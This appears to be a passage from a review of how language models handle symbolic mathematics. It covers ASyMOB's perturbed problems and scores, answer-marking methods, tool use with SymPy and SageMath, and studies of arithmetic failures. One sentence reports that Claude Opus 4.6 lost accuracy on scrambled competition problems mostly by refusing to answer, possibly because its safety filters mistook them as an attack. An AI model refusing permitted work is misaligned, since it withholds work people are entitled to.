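ASyMOB is a much larger set of this kind. Shalyt and colleagues collected 100 seed problems, 55 from university-level benchmarks and mathematics olympiads and 45 of their own. The seeds comprise 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a family of special functions defined by infinite series. They added two to five symbols to each seed by hand, and a program generated the remaining versions, for a total of 35,368 problems.

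One of the seeds asks for the limit, as x approaches 0, of

(2·tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²)

For small x, tan(x/2) is close to x/2 + x³/24, so the expression in brackets is close to 1 + x²/12. The exponent 3/x² grows without bound as x approaches 0, but the limit can be found by taking logarithms. The logarithm of the bracket is about x²/12, and multiplying it by 3/x² gives 1/4. The limit is e^(1/4), or about 1.284.

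**Added symbols.** The version with three symbols is

A·(2·tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²)

Substituting t = Bx turns the bracket back into the seed's bracket, so B does not affect the answer. C multiplies the exponent and A multiplies the result, which gives A·e^(C/4). Setting all three symbols to 1 gives the seed again. The program also removes symbols in every possible combination, to test whether one symbol is enough to cause errors or whether each extra symbol causes more.

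The program replaces the symbols with random whole numbers of up to ten digits. With A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57, the answer is 17·e^(57/4). Other versions contain only one new number, such as C = 838,310, which gives e^(838310/4). In the mildest version, every symbol becomes 1.

**Inserted identities.** The program replaces symbols with expressions that always equal 1. For example, it can turn the exponent into (sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))·3/x², and the answer is still e^(1/4). A harder insertion multiplies the whole expression by

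sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax)

The logarithm here is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, so the numerator is Ax and the fraction equals 1. Shalyt and colleagues used five easy expressions and five hard ones. These versions test the ability to simplify before solving, which Davis found missing from Lample and Charton's problems.

| Change to the seed | Versions of this limit | Versions in the whole set |
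|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| Added symbols | 7 | 1,348 |
| One number | 30 | 3,490 |
| Numbers for every symbol | 11 | 1,100 |
| Two- or three-digit numbers for every symbol, drawn repeatedly | 100 | 10,000 |
| One inserted identity | 30 | 3,490 |
| Identities for every symbol | 120 | 15,840 |

Inserted identities account for 55% of the set, so they dominate any score for the whole of it.

### Scores without code

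Each model attempted each problem once, and a program compared its answer with the reference answer. Some models can run code, but the scores below come from runs without it. The column for numbers leaves out the repeated draws.

| Model | Seeds | Symbols | Numbers | Identities | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 84.7% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
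| o4-mini | 95% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 53.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 38.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 79% | 65.6% | 59.8% | 39.8% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65% | 50.6% | 48.2% | 28.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
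| GPT-4o | 40% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 50% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 26.9% | 27.6% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Average | 70.2% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 42.8% |

Shalyt and colleagues report averages of 74.6% on the seeds and 46.8% on the whole set. These are higher than the averages in the last row because they also include five runs with code, but the fall is about the same size.

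The models differed most on problems with inserted identities. GPT-4.1 fell from 79% on the seeds to 38.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 95% to 84.7%. Most models did worse with several easy identities than with a single hard one.

Limits were the easiest topic, with an average of 54.8% over the thirteen models, and integrals were the hardest, with 39.0%. The other three topics averaged between 40% and 43%. Part of this difference may come from the choice of seeds, since there are only 15 limits.

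Models often solved some draws of a seed and failed others, even though only the numbers changed. On seeds where a model got more than half of the draws right, the average variance of its results was 0.11, about what a model would get by being right seven times out of eight.

### Symbols or numbers

Shalyt and colleagues write that models often do worse with numbers than with symbols, but elsewhere they write that symbols are harder. Both statements could be true, because the second comes from a comparison with one-digit numbers, which are as long as the symbols they replace. The results for numbers in general include numbers of up to ten digits.

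The answer also depends on the model. In the table, nine of the thirteen models did worse with numbers than with symbols, by 1.8 to 5.8 points. Three scored about the same on both, and o4-mini did worse with symbols, by 6.3 points.

In principle, numbers should never be harder. A model could put letters in place of the numbers, solve the problem and substitute the numbers at the end. For example, the integral of x²e^(Fx) is

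e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³

If F is 838,310, the answer can leave 838,310³ as it is. A model that multiplies it out must compute an 18-digit number correctly. Some of the failures with large numbers may therefore be arithmetic errors, as they were for the networks that simplified polynomials.

### Memorised patterns or harder problems

Shalyt and colleagues conclude that the falls suggest reliance on memorised patterns. The best evidence for this is the versions in which every symbol becomes 1. The limit then reads

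1·(2·tan(1·x/2)/(1·x))^(1·3/(1·x)²)

This version adds some clutter to the seed problem but requires no new mathematics. Some of these versions are only 3–4% longer than the seed, yet in some cases the success rate fell by half or more. A model that solves the seed but fails this version depends on how the problem is written.

The other perturbations are weaker evidence, because they also make the problems harder. SymPy has no training data to memorise, but its score also fell, from 100% on the seeds to 56.7% with added symbols and 21.9% with inserted identities. Its perfect score on the seeds is partly due to selection, since the researchers had checked the seeds with computer algebra systems, but its results still show that a solver's score can fall steeply without memorisation.

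Errors also accumulate as a problem gains parts. The researchers confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, so the failures arise when a model has to do everything in one problem. If a model solves 79% of the seeds and handles each inserted expression correctly 90% of the time, three insertions would lower its score to about 58%, even if it had memorised nothing. This failure of compositionality matters in practice, but it would also affect a model that had learned the rules and applied them a little unreliably.

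Length is another possible cause, since perturbed problems contain more symbols. The versions with 1s show that length can't be the only cause, and the researchers also found much longer versions that did not lower scores. Scores also differ between the versions with symbols and those with one-digit numbers, which are equally long. Length may still have contributed to the largest falls, which came from the versions with the longest expressions.

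Contamination would also distort the comparison. If a model had seen seeds and their answers in training, its score on the seeds would be too high, and part of the drop in accuracy on the perturbed problems would come from that inflated score. Shalyt and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps by putting the seed and its answer in the prompt along with the perturbed problem. The table shows the gains in accuracy. The harder versions had three symbols or three-digit numbers.

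| Model | Gain when every symbol is 1 | Average gain on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 43.5 | 6.8 |

Including the seed's answer in the prompt helped two of the models a great deal when the perturbed problem had the same answer, but little when the answer was different. Scores on the harder versions are therefore difficult to inflate by memorising seeds. The researchers suggest that the gains are probably an upper bound on the effect of contamination in training. That is less certain, because the prompt contained only the answer. Textbooks and websites often print the whole solution, which would be more useful for a changed problem.

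The experiment also does not show how much memorisation raised the scores on the seeds themselves. Comparing the 55 seeds from public sources with the 45 that the researchers wrote would be one way to find out. If memorisation explains much of the fall in scores, the fall should be larger for the public seeds.

Another objection is that nobody would set some of these problems on an exam, such as a limit multiplied by sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax). Shalyt and colleagues accept this and describe the hard insertions as diagnostic probes. They argue that similar expressions turn up in the middle of long derivations, for instance after a substitution. That is a good reason to test the skill, but the share of such problems in ASyMOB is a design choice. For judging a model's performance on ordinary work, the symbols column, with an average fall of 15 points, is more relevant than the identities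 column, with an average fall of 32.

### Three models above the trend

The three models at the top of the table kept far more of their seed accuracy on the whole set than the rest did. Shalyt and colleagues divided each model's score on the whole set by its score on the seeds. The ratio is 82–83% for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, 63% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 62% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for Gemma 3n. They call this an apparent "regime shift" in robustness. In a summary of an earlier version, which had 17,092 problems, the Ramanujan Machine group described a potential "phase transition" towards real mathematical understanding.

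The lead of these three models is too large to be explained by sampling error. A model that solves one version of a seed is more likely to solve the others, so Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the 35,368 problems are worth only about 1,440 independent ones. This gives each model's score a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points. The third-best model is 23 points ahead of the fourth, while the top three are within 0.4 points of each other, which is too close to rank them.

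It is harder to establish whether the lead marks a new kind of ability. A steady improvement in reliability can look like a jump when the measure is a ratio of this kind. This can happen, to use invented step counts, if a seed takes 5 steps, a perturbed version takes 15, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting a step right | Seeds solved | Perturbed versions solved | Ratio |
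|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The middle row is close to the real figures for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A model that made one error in a hundred steps instead of five would look much more robust, although only its error rate per step would have changed. On this simple account, the three top models are not above the curve.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that the extra reliability comes from reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 was further trained to reason this way. It scored 78.3% on the whole set, against 45.4% for V3. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reason at length. Long reasoning lets a model simplify an expression first and check its result, which may explain the gap. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was specially trained in formal proof, scored only 0.9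 points more than V3.

Shalyt and colleagues also argue that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning in symbolic mathematics, extending a claim from an earlier study of word problems. Their own results count against such a general claim, since three models solved more than three-quarters of the problems designed to defeat pattern matching. There is good evidence that the weaker models relied on memorised patterns, especially where a few 1s were enough to make them fail, but much less evidence that the top three did.

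### Newer models on other tests

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on 2026 models comes from tests that alter other kinds of problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), for example, put new numbers into 346 calculations and recomputed the answers. Only Kimi K2.6's score changed by more than chance would usually produce (2.3 points), and with several models tested, even that could be chance. The problems are applied calculations, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle symbols, but they suggest that changing the numbers alone no longer causes models much trouble.

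In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME competition without changing the mathematics. They reversed the order of the words, for example, or wrote the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and told the model how to undo the change. Averaged over 13 such changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3 30B and 53% for the small Nemotron 7B. Accuracy also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it refused to answer, so that result doesn't measure its mathematical ability. Its safety filters may have mistaken the scrambled text for an attack.

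Changing a problem's setting hurts language models' performance more than changing its notation. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) presents five versions of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Four versions only rename the variables, sometimes with misleading words or strings of random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the solution.

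One of the problems concerns a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, and asks for the shape with the largest volume for a given surface area. If t is the ratio of height to radius, the best shape satisfies 5t² = 4, so t = 2/√5. The new version has a single, shorter cone. The solver again writes down the volume and the surface, eliminates a variable and differentiates, but the final equation is

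15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0

Its only positive root is about 1.552. The plan is the same and the algebra is clearly worse.

Across 18 models, renaming lowered a model's score by at most 5.6 points, while changing the setting lowered it by up to 15.2 points and by about 10 on average. To check whether the new settings were harder, Hao and colleagues had another language model compare each pair without being told which was the original. It rated 487 of the 1,051 new versions harder and 537 about equal. On the pairs rated about equal, the average score fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. Greater difficulty therefore probably explains most of the fall, although 17 of the 18 models still scored lower on the new versions in these pairs.

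They also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, on a sample of 100 problems. Its score fell from 56.6% to 32.9% when the setting changed, and from 58.8% to 47.1% when random letters replaced the variable names. The size of the first drop is uncertain, because only 76 problems had usable answers for that comparison and the researchers did not separate out the harder versions. Most Putnam problems also ask for proofs, which leave more room for error than an integral or a limit. But added difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop from renaming, because random letters don't change the mathematics.

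## Computer algebra as checker and as tool

Most of the scores so far depend on a program, usually a computer algebra system, that checks whether a model's formula is right. Such systems can also solve many of the problems themselves, so researchers use them both to mark answers and as tools that a model can call.

### One function, many formulas

One of ASyMOB's seed problems asks for y as a function of x when log₂(x) − 2·log₂(y) = 2. The answer is √x/2, but Mathematica gives

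e^((log(x) − 2·log(2))/2)

A fair marker has to accept both formulas because they define the same function. Half of log(x) is log(√x), and subtracting log(2) inside an exponential divides the result by 2.

No program can correctly decide whether two formulas are equal in every case. Davis cites a theorem, published by Daniel Richardson in 1969, that it is undecidable whether an elementary expression is zero everywhere, meaning that no algorithm can always answer correctly. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so the theorem also rules out a perfect marker. The difficulty comes from freely mixing functions such as sines and exponentials. For polynomials, a marker can expand both sides and compare coefficients. Davis describes the check as hard in principle but often fairly straightforward in practice.

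Markers therefore use imperfect methods, which make different mistakes.

| Marking method | A wrong answer it can accept | A right answer it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | One that repeats an error in the answer key | 0.5 when the key has 1/2 |
| Differentiating, or substituting into the equation | y = −x·log(x) as the general solution of xy′ − y + x = 0, which lacks the term Cx | One that the software cannot match to the original problem after differentiating |
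| Simplifying the difference to zero | Almost none | One that contains an identity the software does not recognise |
| Comparing values at random points | 100,001 for 100,000, if the tolerance is 0.002% | One that is undefined or too large to compute at the chosen points |
| A language model as judge | A plausible mistake, or even a meaningless reply | A correct formula in an unusual form |

### How often markers are wrong

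Text matching fails on trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject, such as f(x)=2x when the key has spaces around the equals sign, or (3, ∞) when the key has (3, +∞). Most rule-based checkers tidy up both answers before comparing them, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of marking errors. When rule-based checkers accept an answer to a mathematics problem, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewritten answers.

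The answer key can also be wrong. For the logarithm problem above, Shalyt and colleagues found that the original benchmark gave the answer as "1/2, √x", with a stray comma. A program using that key would reject the correct answer, √x/2. In another benchmark, they found that a model's integral had been rated 5 out of 5 even though it contained x⁸/7 instead of x⁸/8.

Differentiating an indefinite integral avoids both the answer key and the constant of integration. Both sin²(x) and −cos²(x) are correct integrals of 2·sin(x)·cos(x), and they differ by 1, which disappears on differentiation. The problem of equality remains, as Davis pointed out. A formula can also pass this check and still mislead. The derivative of

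(2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3)

is 1/(2 + cos(x)), but the formula is undefined at x = π and jumps there. Anyone who uses it to find the area from 0 to 2π gets 0, while the true area is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. Limits, infinite sums and definite integrals have no check of this kind, so their markers need a trusted value to compare with. Lai and colleagues, who relied on SymPy for indefinite integrals, used a language model as the judge when they extended their training method to general mathematics.

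Simplifying the difference between an answer and the reference rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it misses many right ones. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) used SymPy to check 3,990 answers to research-level problems this way, then had three language models vote on each answer it rejected. SymPy accepted 39.2% of the answers, and the language models accepted another 747. So almost a third of the answers counted as correct had failed the symbolic check, mostly because they were in a different form from the reference.

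Simplification can also run for a very long time, so the marker needs a rule for answers that time out. Counting them as wrong penalises long answers, and counting them as right, as Welleck and colleagues nearly always did, accepts some wrong answers. Shalyt and colleagues leave out answers that neither of their two checks can settle.

Language models recognise unusual forms of an answer more easily than rule-based checkers do, but they also accept more wrong answers. On a set of 500 *MATH* problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. A rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4% on the same set. Some judges also accept replies with no content, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such replies 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time.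 These judges are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones are probably less likely to accept them.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to. The three judges in Snopov and Magai's study agreed unanimously in 97.2% of cases, but Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges count as only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All three judges were also among the models being tested, though Snopov and Magai checked 30% of the disputed answers by hand.

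A common compromise is to start with the strict method, computer algebra. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on quantum field theory. SymPy compared each answer with the reference, and Claude Opus 5 judged only the answers that SymPy could not confirm. The judge also had a worked solution to compare with.

### How ASyMOB marks an answer

Shalyt and colleagues avoided language models as judges. The prompt tells the model to finish with the words "The final answer is:" and one formula in LaTeX, the notation that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Marking then takes four steps:

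1. A program searches the response for the final formula. It first looks for the phrase in the prompt, then for other common formats. This worked for 98% of responses.
2. A fixed program translates the formula into a SymPy expression. When it fails, which happened in about 9% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash does the translation. Gemini sees only the final formula and has no say in whether it is correct. The step as a whole succeeded 96.1% of the time.
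3. SymPy subtracts the reference answer and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For an indefinite integral, any constant will do.
4. The program puts random numbers in place of the variables in both formulas and compares the results, five times in all. The formulas match if the results differ by less than 0.002% every time. For an indefinite integral, the difference can be any size but must be the same all five times.

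An answer counts as correct if it passes either the symbolic or the numerical check. For the logarithm problem, both formulas give 1.5 at x = 9. The numerical check accepts correct answers that SymPy fails to simplify, such as those containing sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax), which equals 1.

The marking is more lenient on arithmetic than it looks, because a model can get the last dozen digits of an 18-digit coefficient wrong and still be within the 0.002% tolerance. Slips in the last digits therefore cannot explain the failures on ASyMOB's large numbers, although slips in the first few digits can.

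The scores may also be slightly too high because the researchers excluded about 6% of answers, which either could not be translated into SymPy or could not be tested by either check. They note that a failed translation usually means a broken or irrelevant answer, which a stricter marker would count as wrong.

### Models that can run code

Shalyt and colleagues tested five models with two prompts. One told the model to assume it had no computer, and the other asked it to solve the problem in Python, where it could use SymPy. The last row shows SymPy's score when given the problems directly.

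| Solver | Seeds, no code | Seeds, code | Identities, no code | Identities, code | Whole set, no code | Whole set, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 9.3% | 15.1% | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 91% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 38.7% | 31.3% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 92% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 87% | 84.7% | 73.2% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
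| SymPy alone | – | 100% | – | 21.9% | – | 39.2% |

Code more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the whole set, but SymPy alone still scored higher. SymPy can solve every seed, so a model that passed each one to it correctly would score close to 100%. GPT-4o scored 76% on the seeds, even with SymPy available.

Code did not help the two strongest models. The drop for o4-mini was within the margin of error, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9 points on the whole set and more than 11 on the problems with inserted identities. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a simple call to SymPy cannot solve the hardest problems, so a model gains from code only if it first breaks the problem down. The prompt may also have contributed, because the models were asked to use Python instead of deciding for themselves when to use it.

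Snopov and Magai gave 15 language models 133 problems based on research papers, first without tools and then with SageMath, a free computer algebra system, and a way to look up its documentation. A model could make up to 15 calls and see the result of each one. Every model scored higher with the tools, including strong ones from 2026, and the average gain was 9.7 points. GPT-5.5 went from 67.7% to 75.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 66.2% to 73.7%, and Qwen 3.7 Max from 42.1% to 69.9%.

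The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference from ASyMOB. Snopov and Magai kept only problems for which computation in SageMath looked feasible. The gain was largest in combinatorics, where a program can list and count cases, and smallest in the analysis of partial differential equations, at 2.2 points. The models also differed in how they used the tool. GPT-5.5 and the Opus models typically finished within four rounds, which suggests they reasoned to an answer and used SageMath to check it. DeepSeek 3.2 used up its limit on 90 of the 133 problems and had one of the lower scores. Kimi K2.7 made 1,421 calls and gained only 1.5 points.

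Adding a checker can make a good model worse. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), an agent split each problem into parts, solved them, checked the parts with SymPy and combined the results. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the plain model solved all 20 every time, which left no room for improvement. The SymPy checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, so the errors probably came from how the model split up the problems. In *SymCode* (2026), models wrote their whole solution as a SymPy program, and accuracy rose by up to 13.6 points on a harder set of benchmarks that included olympiad problems.

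### Problems that need both

Language models can sometimes solve problems that computer algebra systems cannot. SymPy does not recognise two of the five hard identities in ASyMOB as equal to 1, yet language models solved many problems that contained them. WolframAlpha, which runs on the same technology as Mathematica, gave a wrong value for the limit with three added symbols. The correct answer is A·e^(C/4).

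For one integral, GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems all failed when used separately. GPT-4o considered a suitable substitution but reached a wrong answer. The researchers then told it to simplify the integral by substitution and then use computer algebra, and Mathematica solved the simplified version. This is a single example, and the instruction supplied part of the method.

Members of the same research group have since built a system that works this way automatically. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, have a language model propose an answer, which a computer algebra system checks by differentiation or by comparing numbers. If the check fails, the model hears that its answer was wrong and tries again. For the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴), a first attempt might be

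x⁴sin(x⁴)/4

Its derivative is x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴), which has an extra term. Adding cos(x⁴)/4 to the answer removes that term and gives the correct integral.

If feedback does not help, the model proposes a different way to write the problem, and the computer algebra system checks that the new version is equivalent before the model tries to solve it. One example is

∫ dx / (√x·(1 + √(x(2 − x)))^(3/2)), from x = 0 to x = 2

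The model failed on this integral even after feedback. It then suggested the substitution x = 2·sin²(θ), which turns √(x(2 − x)) into sin(2θ). Since 1 + sin(2θ) equals (sin(θ) + cos(θ))², the fractional power disappears, and the integral becomes

2√2 · ∫ cos(θ)/(sin(θ) + cos(θ))³ dθ, from θ = 0 to θ = π/2

Dividing the top and bottom by cos³(θ) and setting t = tan(θ) leaves 2√2 times the integral of 1/(1 + t)³ from 0 to infinity. That integral is 1/2, so the answer is √2.

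The group's short paper in the conference volume *SCML-2026* (Buchberger, Charton and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate failure rates on 400 difficult integrals.

| Model | Failed at first | Failed after feedback | Failed after rewriting too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60% | 50% | 46% |

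Feedback reduced failures for every model, while rewriting helped only the two models at the bottom of the table. Some of the gain from feedback probably comes from the extra attempt, since a model that is right half the time will often succeed on a second try. But extra attempts are useful because the checker identifies the correct one.

A larger run used about 1,500 integrals from benchmarks, the MIT Integration Bee and two books of "(almost) impossible" integrals. Belyy and colleagues report that the leading models solved most of them directly, that feedback and rewriting still added correct solutions, and that rewriting helped the weaker models more. They estimate that answering 100 integrals directly costs $56.30 with GPT-5.5 Pro and $1.74 with DeepSeek V4. The full process costs about six times as much with DeepSeek V4. They give a total of $169.80 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but that seems to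 count the direct attempt twice, since the separate costs add up to about $113.

A checker can also guide the search before there is a final answer. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a model explored about 600 approaches to an integral from physics research. At each step the model wrote a formula and a program to evaluate it, and the system compared the result with a precise numerical value. These checks eliminated more than 80% of the approaches early.

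### Letting a network choose the routine

In the systems above, the language model does the mathematics and the software checks it. Computer algebra is safer for its users when a network makes only the choices that cannot affect correctness. Maple has 13 integration routines, which it traditionally tries in a fixed order until one succeeds. Some have a guard, a quick test of whether the routine is worth trying.

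Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, trained a small transformer for each of 11 Maple integration routines to predict whether the routine would succeed. Some of these routines already have a guard, a quick check that decides whether to try them. For the seven routines without one, the predictions were right 93% to 98% of the time. Trager, a routine with a guard, could solve only 16% of the problems its guard let through, compared with 92% of those the transformer let through. The guards take about a millionth of a second and the transformers almost a tenth of a second, so a transformer saves time only if it prevents a longer failed attempt. A wrong prediction can make Maple waste time or miss a routine that would have worked, but it does not make Maple return a wrong integral.

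Integration routines that succeed on the same problem can give very different formulas. For the integral of sin(x), one Maple routine gives −cos(x) and another gives −2/(1 + tan²(x/2)), which equals −cos(x) − 1. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) trained networks to pick the routine with the shortest answer. The best network read each formula as an expression tree instead of a sequence of symbols, and it chose an optimal routine for nearly 90% of 70,000 new problems. It also did better than Maple's own selection on the company's internal test suite, which was not used for training. This second test was needed because an earlier network of theirs had done well on generated problems but much worse on that suite.

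The same approach has made SymPy faster. Barket and colleagues describe a transformer that other researchers trained on two million pairs of a function and an integration rule. By choosing which rule SymPy should try next, it cut the number of possibilities searched to a sixth and made the process 2.28 times as fast.

### What a score with tools measures

A score with tools measures the model and the software together. To see what the model contributes, a researcher also needs separate scores for each, as in ASyMOB. Without the model-only score, GPT-4o's 76% on the seeds with tools would suggest that the model was fairly good at algebra, when SymPy did most of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with code, by contrast, understates what it can do by reasoning.

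Scores with tools are still the better guide for someone who wants correct integrals and has the software. They reflect whether a model can turn a problem into something the software can solve, write working code and notice when the output is wrong. Models differ widely in these skills. In Snopov and Magai's study, the chance that a SageMath call would succeed right after a failed one ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for the best model.

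Davis's point that a wrong answer can be worse than none applies here, because a percentage of correct answers treats wrong and missing answers the same. Suppose one solver gets 80 of 100 integrals right and 20 wrong, while another gets 75 right and returns nothing for the other 25. The first has the higher percentage, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the second leads by 75 to 60. Barket and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2019 comparison with Mathematica, which counted timeouts and wrong answers as the same kind of failure, although only the network gave wrong answers.

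## How the results compare with findings on arithmetic

Most failures in algebra and calculus have a counterpart in arithmetic, where researchers can more easily trace a wrong answer to a particular step.

### Longer numbers and repeated digits

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, added two-digit numbers perfectly. It got 80.4% of three-digit sums right, 25.5% of four-digit sums and 9.3% of five-digit sums. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) compares these figures with those of a smaller model that only picked out the numbers and the operation and passed them to a calculator. Although it was trained on one-digit sums, the smaller model got every nine-digit sum right. Its skill at finding the numbers in a question carried over easily to longer numbers, unlike GPT-3's skill at adding them.

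Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found similar failures in an even simpler task, copying a number digit by digit. GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but became unreliable when one digit was repeated more than about 30 times. They also trained T5, a smaller Google model, on 2,000 random numbers of up to five digits. T5 could then copy random seven-digit numbers, but it copied only 78% of five-digit numbers correctly when all the digits were the same.

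Qian and colleagues suspect that these models keep track of their position when copying a number by matching the last few digits they wrote against the original. In 3 9 4 3 2, the pair 9 4 occurs once, so the next digit must be 3. In 6 6 6 6 6, the pair 6 6 occurs four times, so matching it doesn't show how many digits have been copied.

They tried to improve T5's addition by putting a different letter in front of each digit and having the model write out every column and carry. With both aids, T5 added numbers of up to five digits perfectly, but it scored 0% on numbers of six to ten digits. In the error they print, the model added only five columns of a six-digit sum before giving its answer.

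In a finer division of the work, the model wrote only a series of moves, such as a step to the left or a call to a program that added one column. After 15 examples of up to five digits, it made no mistakes on sums of up to 30 digits, the longest in the test. Since a program did the adding, this suggests that much of the original difficulty was in keeping track of position.

### Multiplication as a chain of small steps

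Multiplication needs many more steps than addition. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew it as a graph in which each point is a small calculation that depends on earlier ones. For example, to multiply 7 by 49, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 completes the answer, 343. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59%.

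They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to sizes such as three digits by three digits. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Neither training it to write out every step nor a much longer training run that cost $50,000 changed this.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have already seen. The partial calculations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong ones. This is only weak evidence of matching, because a model that had learned the steps as rules would also do best on the steps it had practised most. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit products, a size absent from training, where 82.3% of the correct answers followed at least one wrong step.

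They also proved that the chance of a right answer falls exponentially with the number of steps, if a model has a fixed chance of error at each step and rarely recovers from an error. The proof sets no lower limit on the chance of error. A model with a 0.1% chance of error per step would still get through 50 steps correctly 95% of the time.

Models that have to give the whole product at once learn some of its digits much sooner than others. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, to multiply numbers with three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time. On the middle digits of the longer products, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

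Some digits of a product depend on more of the problem than others. In 47 × 56 = 2,632, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, and the leading digits of the two numbers give a good estimate of the answer's first digit. The 3 depends on 7 × 5, 4 × 6 and a carry of 4. In a product of two five-digit numbers, the middle column adds up five such products and a carry. Deng and colleagues argue that the models collect shortcuts, starting with those that use the fewest input digits, and never learn to multiply. However, their training sets contained at most 64,800 problems, and there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the result may show only what models learn first.

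Other errors also suggest partial shortcuts. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the right one. Errors in the higher digits were more often off-by-one carries. Random slips in the standard procedure would not preserve parity in this way.

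A network can also get most of the partial products right and still fail at multiplication. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network of about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 900 × 3, 80 × 40 and so on. It usually got these products right, including the zeros, and it could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add all the products, up to nine of them, in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

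### Long multiplication without tools

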